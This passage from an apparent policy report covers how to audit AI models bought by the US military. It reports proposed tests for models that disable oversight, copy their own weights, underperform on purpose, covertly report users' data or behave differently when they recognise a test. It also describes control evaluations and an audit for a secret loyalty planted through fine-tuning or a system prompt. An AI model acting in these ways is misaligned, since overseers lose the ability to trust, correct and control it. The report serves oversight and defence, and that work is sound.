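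The government's task force for the accord also has conflicts of interest. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and Michael is a vice chair. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also helps lead it. So the people overseeing the companies' promises include officials from a major customer and from an agency that can bring antitrust cases against the companies.

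| Evaluator | What it can see | Who gets the findings | Main gap for a military model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Public models, and what companies choose to share | The Commerce Department; sometimes the public | Belongs to the executive branch |
| NSA | Unreleased models from companies that take part | Defence and intelligence officials | Belongs to the buyer and works in secret |
| Auditors under the accord | The company's controls, as far as the company allows | A committee of the company's board | Probably can't see what the military does with its copy |

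Only four of the eight companies with classified-network agreements signed the accord. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter rules might bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have an obvious self-interest, but the accord's text does have the gap they describe.

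Anthropic has published more detail than the accord asks for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is getting access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. The company says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own its shares. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can withdraw the access it grants. The arrangement currently has little practical value for the Pentagon because the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic's models.

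### Using prototype agreements to secure tests

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes that buyers secure testing rights before committing to a large order, when they have the most power over a supplier. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, so they are recommending more of the work their employer does. Apollo tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend.

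Pistillo and Stix list eight behaviours to test for, including disabling oversight, copying the model's own weights elsewhere, deliberately doing badly in tests, and secretly reporting users' information to outsiders. They concede that no test can show that a model is reliable, and compare their approach to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust somebody.

Because a check like this can miss things, they add control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around the model would prevent harm even if the model were untrustworthy. Human testers try to defeat the safeguards, and must be at least as good at it as the model would be.

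Testers would start in a controlled setting and move the model to realistic work only if it did well. The first real tasks would be unclassified and low-stakes, such as processing documents. If a monitor then flagged a suspicious answer, testers would rerun the conversation thousands of times in the laboratory to see what the model might have done next.

The agency would first write down what failure rate it would accept, how many tests it would run and what access the testers would have. For some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate could be zero. Suppose the Army wanted an agent to plan convoy routes and would accept secret reporting in at most one run in 1,000. About 3,000 runs without a case would give the Army 95% confidence that the rate was below that limit. This assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in service, but Pistillo and Stix note that models are getting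 better at recognising tests.

The contractual part of the proposal uses "other transaction" agreements, which let the two sides negotiate most of the terms. The Pentagon used them for its four 2025 deals with AI developers. Each prototype agreement contains success metrics, and an official must find that the supplier has met them before the prototype counts as complete. A successful prototype can lead directly to a production agreement. Pistillo and Stix would put the failure rates and the testers' access into the metrics, so that a supplier that refused or failed the tests would not get the larger production agreement.

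This proposal is the most practical of the group because it needs no new law or institution. It would also cover some models that outsiders may never see because companies build them only for classified use. But it protects the buyer from the supplier and not the other way round. The Pentagon would write the metrics and judge the results, and some metrics can be subjective. An official who wanted a loyal model could choose metrics that don't test for loyalty.

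### What an auditor would need

Suppose an Army office fine-tunes a commercial model to summarise investigations into officer misconduct, and somebody has trained it to play down findings against one general. A congressional team has to decide whether the model is fit to use.

An audit team might write 200 invented reports and have the model summarize each one with 50 different officers' names. It might find that the model leaves out the main finding in about eight of the 200 summaries for most names, but in 30 for one general, which is far too many to be chance. The test works only if the general's name is on the list. In experiments on secret loyalties, auditors who didn't know whom to suspect found nothing. An evaluator who works for the general might hesitate to include that name, so the evaluator's independence affects the result as well as the audit's credibility.

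Prompting alone could miss a subtler loyalty, so the audit team also needs the model's weights. It should have both the vendor's original and the Army's fine-tuned version, with a hash to show that the fine-tuned version is the one in use. Forethought recommends taking a hash immediately after training and storing it in several safe places.

Training records are the best evidence of what happened before the first hash. Forethought's list includes the training data, the code that trained the model, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other logs. If a company won't show all of these to outsiders, Forethought would let an internal team do the deeper audit. This is a weak substitute when the team would be investigating its own chief executive. Auditors could at least learn who had access to the weights from the reports that the Banks-Gillibrand bill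 would require.

In this case the vendor's records would show nothing wrong, because the change happened in the Army's office. Auditors therefore also need the government's fine-tuning data and system prompts. A single line in a system prompt could protect the general without any training. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records, which would make such a line much harder to hide. Companies can't keep these logs, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to talk to Congress.

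Security clearance could be the slowest requirement to meet. If an audit firm waited 18 months, as Anthropic did, and the Army changed models every two months, the firm would miss nine versions. The executive branch also largely controls who gets access to secret programmes, so it could keep out an unwelcome auditor by delaying clearance. Congress would need to clear a standing team in advance and require any refusal to be issued by a deadline, with reasons.

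Independence from the developer is fairly easy to define. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should also control what they write and disclose what access they had. These conditions address ties to AI companies, so a firm that depended on Pentagon contracts could meet them, though it would still have to disclose and reduce that conflict of interest. For military models, neither the vendor nor the office seeking the model should be able to choose or dismiss the auditor.

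The power to delay deployment is the hardest to arrange. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give the power to carry out the law to an official it can remove, so a congressional auditor probably couldn't order the Army to stop a deployment. A law could instead require the Army to wait ten working days between giving the auditors a model and deploying it. A named senior official could end the wait early for an urgent need, but would have to give a written reason to both parties' leaders on the armed services committees. This would keep a single chain of command and make that official answerable for ignoring a warning.

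Ten working days would take up about half of the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, so the rule should cover only uses where a hidden loyalty could do serious harm, such as intelligence, investigations and weapons. It should also apply before deployment, because once personnel depend on a system, NSPM-11 forbids commercial entities, which would include a private audit firm, from being able to prevent its use without the government's approval.
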